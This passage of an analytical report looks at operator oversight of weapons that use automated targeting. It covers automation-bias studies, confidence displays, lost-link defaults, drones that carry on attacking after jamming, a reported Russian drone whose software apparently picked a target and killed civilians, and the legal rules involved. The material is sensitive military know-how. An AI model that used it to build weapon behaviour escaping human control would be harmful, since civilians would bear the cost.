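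The other option is to spend 20 seconds watching the vehicle for signs of civilian use, such as children getting out. The operator would see such a sign half the time if the vehicle is civilian and 2 percent of the time if it is military. If the operator sees one, the chance that the vehicle is military falls to 43 percent, and the operator should hold fire. If no sign appears, the chance rises to 97 percent. Watching the vehicle cuts the expected harm almost in half if the vehicle does not escape in the meantime.

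The second program does badly because its errors tend to coincide with those of the first. People's errors can coincide too. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, recalls authorising fire when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The fire went to the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped. More reports of enemy movement would have made him more confident in the mistake, so the software could have helped only if it had data that contradicted those reports, such as the Rangers' current positions.

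A useful display shows where each piece of evidence comes from. Three reports based on one radar track should look like one piece of evidence. On Vincennes, three other members of the watch supported the report of a descent, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached that view independently.

This test also justifies leaving some information out. Altitude may determine the operator's decision about an aircraft but is useless for a truck on a road. But designers cannot foresee every target, and a reading they removed as irrelevant may be the one that exposes an error. The TADMUS approach is a reasonable compromise because it first shows the facts likely to determine the decision and keeps the raw data one step away.

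### Experiments on automation bias

The crew of Vincennes believed each other over an accurate machine, which is the opposite of automation bias. Automation bias can also make an operator miss a problem because no alarm has gone off. Gettysburg's crew came closer to this bias, because they treated a faulty system's silence as meaningful.

In her 2004 review, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Mary Cummings argues that people tend to disregard contrary information or stop looking for it once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She recommends leaving more of the decision to the person when conditions change quickly and the decision aid cannot be perfectly reliable.

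In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested which kind of automated aid does the least damage when it is wrong. Eighteen people matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One kind of aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended what to do. The aids were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

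People worked faster with reliable help of any kind than by hand. When the aids were 80 percent reliable, wrong recommendations harmed accuracy more than wrong information did. When they were 60 percent reliable, both kinds of error harmed performance. The researchers conclude that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should give people organised information or a way to inspect the raw data. This supports the TADMUS preference for status displays, although the sample was small.

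The result also implies that better software can make operators less effective at catching errors. Suppose a classifier misidentifies 20 percent of targets and operators catch 60 percent of its errors, so that errors on 8 percent of all targets get through. If a new version misidentifies only 5 percent, but operators trust it more and catch only 20 percent of its errors, 4 percent get through. The weapon is safer, but the operator adds much less to its safety. A commander who assumed that operators still caught 60 percent of errors would expect 2 percent to get through, half the true figure.

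In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had participants in simulated drone strikes view brief images of targets, identify each as an enemy or a civilian, and choose whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could revise both answers. In two experiments, participants reversed themselves in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. How human the robot looked made only a modest difference, but people who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more.

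If someone who is right 70 percent of the time receives random advice that contradicts them on half the targets, and they give way in 60 percent of those cases, their accuracy falls to 58 percent. But the participants did not know that the advice was random, and a person who has seen a picture for a moment and is unsure may sensibly defer to an adviser they believe to be better. Their mistake was to assume the adviser was better without evidence. A display could correct this by showing how often the adviser had been right.

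Training's effect on automation bias may depend on how much people learn. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The study measured people's experience rather than assigning it, so something else about the experienced group could explain the difference.

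None of these participants was a trained weapon operator on a real watch. Such an operator would know the equipment better and take the consequences more seriously, but might also trust the equipment more after seeing it give the right answer many times. The experiments are good evidence that people defer too much to machines under uncertainty, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often a particular crew would do so.

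### A single confidence score

A score such as "94 percent military" takes a fraction of a second to read, which makes it attractive when time is short. The score helps if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 94 in every 100 targets with that score are military. The operator can then spend more time on the targets with lower scores.

A changing score can also help the operator notice that something is going wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave 30 flight instructors a simulated aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who saw continual updates of the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

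Unlike ice, however, military targets may be disguised, and a weapon may encounter some unlike any in its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a targeting program trained in one environment will produce confident, wrong answers in another. Its example is a program trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. The older software in Patriot and Aegis follows fixed rules that an engineer can trace after an accident, while a trained network may fail without any sign that its input differs from its training data. The confidence score would then be least reliable for unfamiliar targets, which are the ones the operator most needs help judging.

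Even in a familiar place, a score can mislead if operators don't know what it measures. Suppose a program flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. Its maker might call it 95 percent accurate. If 50 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, the program would flag about 48 of those 50 and about 48 of the 950 civilian vehicles. A flagged vehicle would be as likely to be civilian as military.

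It is usually better to show the operator a record of results than a percentage, such as "of the last 50 vehicles flagged in this area, 41 proved to be military". The record takes a few seconds longer to read, but it accounts for the local traffic and shows how small the sample is. To compile it, someone has to find out what the vehicles were, which is difficult after a strike has destroyed them. Crews could instead run the program on vehicles they have already identified by other means. Where neither record exists, "not tested here" would be more informative to the operator than a percentage.

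### Explanations

An explanation of why the system reached its conclusion helps when the operator can check it against other evidence. If the software reports that it classed a truck as a rocket launcher because of the tubes on its roof, the operator can zoom in on the roof and may find that the tubes are drainpipes. This check takes seconds, and the result bears on the decision whether or not it confirms the classification.

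Other explanations only make the conclusion more persuasive. A patch of colour on the image may show that the software based its conclusion on the truck without showing why the truck is military. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The tasks involved reading text, with no enemy and no lives at risk, but an operator who cannot test an explanation has the same reason to be swayed by it.

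Explanations also take time to read. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds, more than a quarter of the 38 seconds available on the ship. A crew defending a ship needs two or three labelled facts, such as "climbing" and "IFF faulty", shown in a fixed position. A loitering munition operator with four minutes to spare can use the fuller TADMUS arrangement.

That arrangement depends on having counter-evidence to list. If the classifier has to supply the evidence against its own conclusion, a confident mistake will come with an empty column, which the operator may take as further proof. The counter-evidence has to come from sources the classifier did not use, such as flight schedules, the reported positions of friendly forces or a map of hospitals. When the column is empty, the display should also show which sources the system searched, because "nothing found in the flight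 schedule" means little if the schedule is out of date.

### A forced check before approval

The remaining option is to make operators think before they can approve. A console might require them to enter their own identification of the target before it shows the machine's, or to open the live image and count the people nearby. Cowen and Williams favour a similar design, which they have not tested. Its display sets out the steps of the decision and makes the user criticise them and consider alternatives.

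Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested the general idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by having 199 participants make decisions about meals with help from an imperfect AI. Some had to decide before seeing its advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. However, participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Military operators who dislike a check may look for ways around it, and commanders who are short of time may let them.

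The check also has to test for likely errors, which the reported check of Lavender's targets did not. A box marked "I have verified the target" is even weaker, because an operator can tick it without looking. A question such as "How many people are within 50 metres?" is harder to answer without looking, and supervisors can later compare the answers with the recorded video. During training, they can also insert a few simulated targets with known errors and measure how many the check catches.

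There isn't always time for a forced check. If one missile is coming, an eight-second check leaves 30 of the ship's 38 seconds. If five arrive together and one operator has to handle them all, the checks alone take 40 seconds. The system could require a check only when something is out of place, such as a "missile" that is climbing or a contact on an airliner's route. The trigger must not depend on the classifier's confidence, for the same reason that the length of the window should not. For the British Tornado, a nearby flight path for returning aircraft would have been a better trigger than a low confidence score.

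A forced check is riskier under a veto scheme, because the weapon attacks if the window closes while the operator is still counting people. Designers could pause the countdown until the operator finishes, but the attack would then depend on the operator completing a step, which makes it an approval scheme in practice. If they leave the countdown running, the console should at least offer a "need more time" button that holds fire for a fixed period. Otherwise the weapon will attack even when the operator is partway through finding an error, just as it would if the operator had no objection.

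## What a missing response means and what a system can do about it

A weapon receives no response whether its operator is still checking the target or has collapsed at the console. A missing response can have at least six causes, and each calls for a different action.

| Why no answer came | Most useful action | Available clue |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is still thinking | Extend the window if time remains | The operator has opened the image and is using the controls |
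| The operator is overloaded | Pass the proposal to someone else | Many other proposals are open on the same console |
| The operator has left or is hurt | Pass the proposal on and raise an alarm | Nobody has touched the console for some time |
| The operator has declined without pressing anything | Do not attack | None that is reliable |
| The operator never saw the prompt | Repeat it in another form | The prompt appeared, but nobody acknowledged it |
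| No message can reach the operator | Try another link, then follow instructions set before launch | The link check fails |

Carey writes in his Lieber Institute essay that human approval of every attack depends on a communications link, time to decide and an operator who can pay attention. Even when all three are present, the operator can miss a prompt or decline without pressing anything.

### Telling the causes apart

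A broken link is the easiest cause to detect. The weapon and the console exchange a short automatic signal, often called a heartbeat, perhaps once a second, and the weapon counts how many fail to arrive. Suppose interference destroys 30 percent of these signals at random. If the weapon declares the link lost after one missing signal, false alarms will be constant. Three in a row go missing by chance about 3 percent of the time, and five in a row about 0.2 percent, but waiting for five takes five seconds, a sixth of a 30-second dive. Real jamming comes in bursts, so long gaps would be more common than in this example.

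A working link shows only that the equipment is connected. An automatic receipt from the console can confirm that the proposal appeared on the screen, and a "seen" button can confirm that a person noticed it. If the receipt arrives but nobody presses the button, the console can repeat the prompt as a sound or show it on another screen.

Receipts can also go missing. If an operator refuses an attack and gets no confirmation, the refusal may never have reached the munition, or it may have arrived and the receipt was lost on the way back. Asking for a receipt for the receipt leaves the same doubt about the last message sent. The operator therefore should not let friendly troops approach the target on the assumption that the munition has broken off the attack.

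The operator's activity gives further clues about why a response is missing. For software agents, *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes recording how long human reviewers take to decide, how often they refuse and how often they open the evidence, in order to detect careless approval. Similar records could help explain silence. An operator who is zooming in on the image is probably still thinking, and one with nine other proposals open is probably overloaded. If nobody has touched the console for two minutes, the operator may have left or be hurt. A more direct test, used in some train cabs, is to require the driver to press a pedal or button at intervals, but this would give a weapon operator another task at the busiest moments.

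It is hard to tell an operator who is still thinking from one who has decided against the attack. Under an approval scheme, operators have little reason to press "no", because doing nothing also prevents the attack. But if the system treats the silence as a missed prompt and sends the proposal to a second person who approves it, the weapon will carry out an attack that the first person had refused. Requiring operators to press "no" even when doing nothing would also prevent the attack avoids this.

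No published study appears to have measured how accurately a console can tell these causes apart. Oktenli's rule of waiting for a limited time and then aborting doesn't require it to. His first Modern War Institute article gives the operator four possible outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort. The wait-then-abort rule is easy to test, but it means aborting some attacks that the operator would have approved after a second alert.

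### Holding, circling and asking someone else

A system has more choices than attacking or giving up, though few weapons allow all of them.

| Action | Weapons that allow it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Guns, and missiles still on the launcher | The threat gets closer |
| Circle | Loitering munitions | Battery life, and the target may leave |
| Extend the window | Any weapon with time to spare | A later attack, perhaps with no second shot |
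| Ask a second person | Weapons with a crew or a network | Time for that person to understand the case |
| Return and land | Recoverable drones | Battery reserve, and a warhead near friendly troops |
| Divert to a safe impact point | Some cruise missiles, and drones that can still steer | The weapon, and harm to anyone at that point |
| Self-destruct | Weapons with a mechanism for it | The weapon, and falling debris |

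The ship can hold fire for the 38 seconds in its time budget, and for another 15 if the crew gives up the second shot. After that, waiting longer means accepting a hit if the contact is a missile.

A loitering munition has more time. AeroVironment's product page *Switchblade 600* lists an endurance of at least 40 minutes and a loitering speed of 113 km/h for the American anti-armour munition. Reaching a target 40 km away at that speed takes about 21 minutes, which leaves about 19 minutes for circling.

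With a *wave-off* command, the operator can also call off a Switchblade attack that has already begun, then attack the same target or a different one. Seapower gives the example of non-combatants who appear too close to the target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that makers usually describe an operator who authorises the strike, watches it over a two-way link and can abort it. One exception is the Israeli Harpy, which attacks air defences and which many analysts class as autonomous. Bode and Watts caution that public information reveals little about how much control operators have in practice.

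Someone has to send a wave-off, so it does not help when no response arrives. But a munition that can pull out of a dive on command could also do so automatically if the link fails early enough.

A recallable weapon can also give the operator more time. The Latvian company Origin Robotics makes Blaze, a small interceptor that destroys drones. The company claims in an announcement, *Origin Robotics unveils BLAZE* (Aviation & Defence Universe), that crews can launch it before they are certain what the target is, because they can still order it to return or self-destruct. The crew can then use the flight time to identify the target. If the ship's interceptor worked this way, it would add most of its 20-second flight to the 38 seconds available for the decision.

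Early launch is riskier if silence after launch means attack, because the crew must then veto an attack rather than approve it. The Blaze interceptor instead requires another decision when it comes within striking range, prompting the operator to choose between attacking, returning and self-destructing, according to Janes. Calling off the attack still depends on the radio link, which Origin Robotics describes as resistant to jamming in EDR Magazine's *Origin Robotics counter-UAS interceptor Blaze*.

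Asking a second person helps when the first is overloaded or hurt. Suppose each of two officers answers 80 percent of proposals in time. If their lapses are unrelated, at least one will answer 96 percent of proposals in time. In a mass attack both are likely to be overloaded at once, so the gain will be smaller. If the system waits 20 of the ship's 38 seconds before alerting the second officer, that officer has only 18 seconds to understand a new case. Showing both officers the proposal from the start avoids this delay, but each may then leave it to the other.

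### Returning, diverting and self-destructing

A warhead already in the air still has to go somewhere if the system holds fire. Blaze destroys itself if its link breaks, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting. This prevents an unconfirmed attack, but the enemy drone may get through and debris may fall on people below.

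Landing preserves the weapon. Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1, a reusable loitering munition, has a mechanical fuze that lets the operator disarm it during or after flight, and an indicator that shows when it is safe to approach, according to Shephard's *Teledyne FLIR white paper provides guidance on reusable loitering munitions*. If the link has failed, the operator cannot disarm it in flight. The munition would have to disarm itself, or someone would have to be ready to deal with it when it landed still armed.

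Some cruise missiles can divert without an operator's command. Storm Shadow, a British-French missile, follows a programme that planners load before launch, and nobody can redirect it or order it to self-destruct in flight. Near the target it climbs and compares the view from its infrared camera with a stored image. If it cannot find the target and the risk to civilians or their property is high, it can fly to a crash point instead.

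The missile diverts to a crash point when its camera fails to confirm the target. The same manoeuvre would work when an operator does not respond, although a missing response gives no information about what the camera sees. In both cases, planners must choose the crash point in advance, and someone may be there when the missile arrives. A camera match does not make the attack safe, because it confirms that the right building is there but not who is inside.

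A munition could try several of these actions in turn. For example, it could circle for two minutes while searching for another link, then fly to an empty field. It would need to keep enough battery for that flight, which would take a Switchblade about two minutes at its loitering speed if the field were 4 km away. In the last few seconds of a dive, a munition has no time to circle or return, and may only be able to hit the target or steer into the ground beside it.

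### Lost link in Ukraine

In Ukraine the link often fails in those last seconds. Jamming is one reason, and the equipment can be another. UNIAN reports that the Hornet, a strike drone Ukraine uses, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that a steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite.

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that both armies have put increasing effort into machine vision since at least mid-2023. A drone with machine vision stores an image of the target and follows the target even if it moves. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* distinguishes this from a simpler autopilot that holds the drone's last course, which may be enough to hit a parked tank. The early footage it describes did not show which system the drones used.

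Use has since spread widely. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reports that Ukraine has introduced dozens of these systems and put some of them in thousands of drones. A pilot, call sign Mex, told Reuters that without the software he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Ukraine maintains that a human must make every decision to strike.

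Usually, the operator finds a target and marks it on the video, and the software steers the drone towards it. The operator can still change course while the link holds, but if the link fails, the drone continues and attacks.

Ukraine's position implies that the software is completing an attack a person has already approved. The operator saw this tank and meant to destroy it, and a fire-and-forget missile would work in much the same way. But until the link failed, the operator could still call off the attack, so doing nothing during the dive meant letting it continue. The attack had moved from an approval scheme to a veto scheme, and after the link failed the operator could no longer veto it.

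Both descriptions are accurate, because one concerns the choice of target and the other the choice to continue. "Completion" is the better description if the operator knew the link might fail and accepted that recall might be impossible, and the weapon had only a few seconds of flight left. It becomes less convincing the longer it has been since the operator last looked.

Estimates of that time vary. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former Ukrainian drone operator, describes software that covers the last seconds, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Carey writes that the human contribution often ends hundreds of metres from impact. Mex mentions placing a marker two or three kilometres from a car during the approach. If he meant that the drone was still that far away, the time could be much longer. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about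 11 seconds and 2.5 km in 90 seconds.

Another solution is to keep the link by using fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that carries the signal and so have no radio link to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, so even these drones need a default action.

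### A scene that changes after the link drops

If the link drops for 90 seconds, a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h can cover 1.5 km in that time. An operator might approve a strike on a truck on an empty road and then lose the link, and the drone might follow the truck into a market. The target is still the one the operator chose, but the expected harm to civilians is now higher than the operator accepted.

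If the software switches to another vehicle, the operator's approval does not cover the attack. Mex says his system has a memory bank of motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that it moves a marker onto a nearby car. This helps him aim while he can see the result. But if two similar cars pass each other after the link drops, the software might follow the wrong one, and nobody could correct it.

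One remedy is to attach limits to the approval. The operator could allow the drone to continue for 15 seconds without a link, within 100 metres of where the operator last saw the target, and only if the software has tracked the target without a break. Oktenli notes in his second article for the Modern War Institute that US policy similarly calls for a weapon to stop or seek further operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within its limits. The operator could also mark a patch of empty ground for the drone to steer to if it broke a limit.

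Strict limits would cancel many strikes that the operator would still want, because a car at 60 km/h leaves a 100-metre circle in six seconds. Loose limits would let the drone follow the truck into the market. Neither would prevent a strike on a parked truck when a family walks up to it. That would require software that can recognise civilians during a dive and steer the drone away in time.

According to the Ukrainian account that UNIAN repeats, some drones that lost their signal during Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected targets. This is closer to prior authorisation than to the completion of an approved strike, because people had chosen the route but the software's detection of a target triggered the warhead.

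An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes how an operator can guide a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies the target without contact with the operator. He warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

That may have happened on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to an area and its software apparently chose the target. The account relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. If the account is right, nobody had approved an attack on that target, so the strike cannot count as completing an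 approved attack.

It will often be hard to tell which kind of attack took place. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that weapons working with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. The last frame to reach the operator would show what they approved, but not what was there at impact. A drone could record the rest on board, but the recording would have to survive the explosion.

### Regaining permission after an interruption

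If a lost link comes back, the weapon needs a rule for when it may attack again, and an enemy who can interrupt the link will try to exploit that rule.

Oktenli proposes that a weapon should lose permissions at once when the evidence behind them gets worse, and regain them slowly. Otherwise, a weapon near a threshold could repeatedly gain and lose permission to attack, which he calls "permission flapping". Engineers prevent similar switching in a thermostat by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. In a weapon, one clean camera frame should not be enough to restore permission after 30 seconds of bad data.

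His proposal has four parts:

- Designers define what must be true for each action, such as tracking a target or attacking it. The conditions may cover the sensors, the target's identity, the weapon's position and the operator's status.
- A failed condition removes the permission immediately, while recovery requires good evidence that lasts.
- A restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it, and lapses if the target track, the software version or the navigation data changes.
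- Testers jam and deceive the weapon to find out whether it loses permission when it should or regains it too early.

The third part would also guard against launches like the one Hawley describes near Karbala, because a permission tied to one track would not carry over to another.

*Making Agents More Consistent* takes a similarly cautious approach, letting a software agent lose autonomy without anyone's authorisation but requiring a human to set the policy for granting more.

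Slow recovery lets an enemy prevent an attack with very little jamming. Suppose a weapon needs ten seconds of clean signal to regain permission, and an enemy jams it for one second in every ten. The clean intervals last only nine seconds, so the weapon never regains permission. With instant recovery, it would have permission 90 percent of the time. Oktenli is right, though, that instant recovery lets an enemy influence when a weapon may attack.

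His proposal offers a way around this by also letting fresh operator input or independent evidence restore permission. An operator could use a nine-second gap to look at a current image and approve the attack again. That works only if the image and the answer both get through and the operator can decide in the time left. That time may be too short to find a hidden error.

The enemy can exploit either default. If weapons abort when they lose contact, jamming can protect a target. If they proceed, jamming can prevent an operator from stopping an attack on a decoy. Oktenli answers the objection that continuous jamming would create a sanctuary by arguing that a weapon without permission to attack can still be useful. It could keep navigating, track the target, relay data, move to a better position or return. Some classes of target could also stay open to attack if several independent sensors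 on the weapon agree.

Tracking the target without attacking is a convincing default for a parked vehicle, because the munition can keep watching until the link returns or another weapon arrives. It is less convincing for a rocket launcher about to fire on a barracks, because tracking the launcher does not stop the rockets. Letting the weapon attack when its own sensors agree could stop them, but someone would have to decide before the weapon is launched that it may attack rocket launchers as a class without a reply.

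## What law and policy require, and who answers for a strike nobody stopped

Someone decides in advance whether a weapon may attack if its operator doesn't reply, and the law may limit that choice. The law of war sets out what people must do before and during an attack, but it has no rule about countdown timers or default actions. These duties appear chiefly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine, but Israel has not. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

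### The duties in Additional Protocol I

| Article | Duty | Bearing on time or default |
|---|---|---|
| 57(2)(a) | Do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian | A needlessly short window is hard to justify |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | An unanswered prompt leaves the doubt in place |
| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not in military use | The same |
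| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that civilian harm would be excessive | Someone may have to keep watching and be able to stop the weapon |

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. The Protocol gives no number of seconds, but under this definition, what is feasible depends on the time available. A ship's crew with 38 seconds has to do what it can in that time. If a loitering munition's operator has 270 seconds but the timer allows only 10, the timer prevents checks the operator would otherwise have time to make. Whoever set it would struggle to argue that they had done everything feasible, unless there was a military reason to hurry, such as a link about to fail.

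The duty to verify applies to people who plan or decide on an attack. Under an approval scheme, that includes the operator. Under a veto scheme, the person who decided may be a commander who switched on a mode hours before any target appeared. That commander must do much of the verification in advance, by finding out which objects could meet the weapon's criteria and what civilian traffic will pass through the area.

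The presumption of civilian status makes it hard to defend an attack by default when the target's status is in doubt. Any doubt that was enough to protect a person before the system asked the operator remains after the operator fails to answer. But the Protocol doesn't state how much doubt is enough. If any doubt counted, a 99 percent chance that the target was military would not justify an attack, and few attacks would be lawful. Britain declared that Article 50 applies only when substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their own troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but since July 2023 it has told commanders in its Law of War Manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

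Article 52 covers doubt about how people are using a normally civilian object, such as a family car that may be carrying ammunition. It does not clearly cover a blurred shape that could be a car or a rocket launcher, because nobody yet knows whether the object is normally civilian. Article 50 would still protect the people inside.

These rules mainly protect civilians on land, so the ship case falls mostly outside them. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) sets a looser standard of "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. An airliner approaching a warship therefore has less detailed protection under the Protocol than a car on a road, although customary law also protects the airliner.

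### Attacks that nobody can call off

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is hard to apply to a fire-and-forget missile or to a drone that has lost its link. Lawyers can interpret that duty in two ways.

On the narrower reading, the duty binds only people who can still stop the attack. Britain's declaration limits it this way, to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The rule also applies only once it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful, and after the link fails there may be nobody watching who could notice this. Long practice supports this reading, since nobody can recall a bullet, an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, and the states that wrote Article 57 did not think they were banning these weapons.

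On the broader reading, the duty lasts until impact because the attack is still under way. Otherwise an attacker could escape the duty by choosing not to look. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. A force that uses a munition it cannot recall when a recallable one is available has given up a precaution it could have taken.

The comparison with a shell depends on how long the weapon is out of anyone's control. A person on foot covers about 40 metres in the 30 seconds a shell is in the air. In the 20 minutes that a loitering munition might search after losing contact, the same person could walk 1.7 km and a car at 60 km/h could travel 20 km. Unlike someone firing a shell, the person who launched the munition could not have had a fair idea of who would be near the target at impact.

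The narrower reading is more convincing as an interpretation of "cancel or suspend", since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The duty to choose weapons carefully is a better basis for the broader reading, because it applies before launch, when people still have alternatives. The broader reading would not prohibit every weapon that cannot be recalled. If the enemy is jamming all the links, no munition can be recalled, and the commander has to decide whether an attack without recall is lawful, given how much could change before impact.

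Some targets are more likely than others to lose their military role before a weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A tank does not turn into a civilian vehicle in the same way. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. This would make being unable to recall a weapon less dangerous, but software could still mistake a bus for a tank, and civilians could still walk up to a real one.

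### The termination clause in Directive 3000.09

US policy is more specific than the Protocol about when a weapon must stop. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot meet those limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

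Suppose a commander authorises a loitering munition to attack certain vehicles within 20 minutes and inside a five-kilometre circle, and the link fails after five minutes. The munition is still within its limits, so the clause allows it to attack during the remaining 15 minutes. If it has not finished by then, it must stop or ask for instructions, and without a link it can only stop. The directive therefore makes aborting the default once a weapon has reached its limits and nobody can answer. A veto scheme that attacks when an operator has not answered a prompt for ten seconds still complies with the clause, as long as the attack stays within the limits.

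The 2023 directive added the limit on area, as Scharre notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so 12 hours and 10,000 square kilometres would count as limits if a commander intended them. Scharre also notes that "sufficient confidence" replaced the stricter "ensure".

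The 2023 directive mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure, and it requires programmes to reduce the probability and consequences of such failures. It has no separate clause on lost communications, but the 2012 edition required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select targets that an operator had not already chosen. That rule would have allowed a drone to finish a strike its operator had approved, as many Ukrainian drones do, but not to look for another target.

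Part of the old rule survives as an approval requirement. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text it generally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Those officials can approve the drone if they are satisfied that, among other things, its design meets the termination clause.

Some supervised weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against urgent or mass attacks, if they target equipment rather than people. Under the 2012 edition, people had to be located with an exempt weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre notes that the 2023 edition also exempts networked defences whose operators are elsewhere. This change makes it easier to field supervised weapons that can lose contact with their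 supervisors.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not extend to the termination clause in the directive's general policy section, so a weapon under a waiver would still have to stop or seek operator input when it reached its limits. But the senior officials would not have to verify before development that it would do so.

The directive sets no minimum decision window. It doesn't specify whether a weapon that reaches its limits should stop or request operator input before continuing, how long it may wait for a reply, or where a warhead already in flight should go. However, it requires the interface to make clear "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform", which a bare countdown arguably doesn't do.

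### Changes in US policy during 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over force, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But a strategy can omit a requirement without repealing the directive that contains it. In June, Bloomberg News still described the human-judgement rule as current policy, in a story republished by NDTV, and the president's order that month to update the directive also implied that it was in force. The January strategy is therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than of a change in the rule.

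In February the department also rejected Anthropic's limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI then agreed to allow "any lawful use" of its products, according to Human Rights Watch. Under such a contract, the law and the Pentagon's own policy, not the supplier, set the limits on a weapon's default action.

In April the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets. According to Bloomberg, which reviewed the unclassified but non-public document, it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate actions in current systems. If applied to firing a weapon, this would replace approval schemes with veto schemes. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". These passages come from a chapter about the future, so they describe what the military expects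 rather than authorising a particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the effects and timing of operations in their areas.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot and Phalanx have had modes that select and strike targets autonomously for decades, so the second claim can be true only if their older, rule-based software does not count as AI.

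The president's 90-day deadline for the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive, though it may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the April doctrine. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggested that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare, but the order gives few details about what the new directive should permit.

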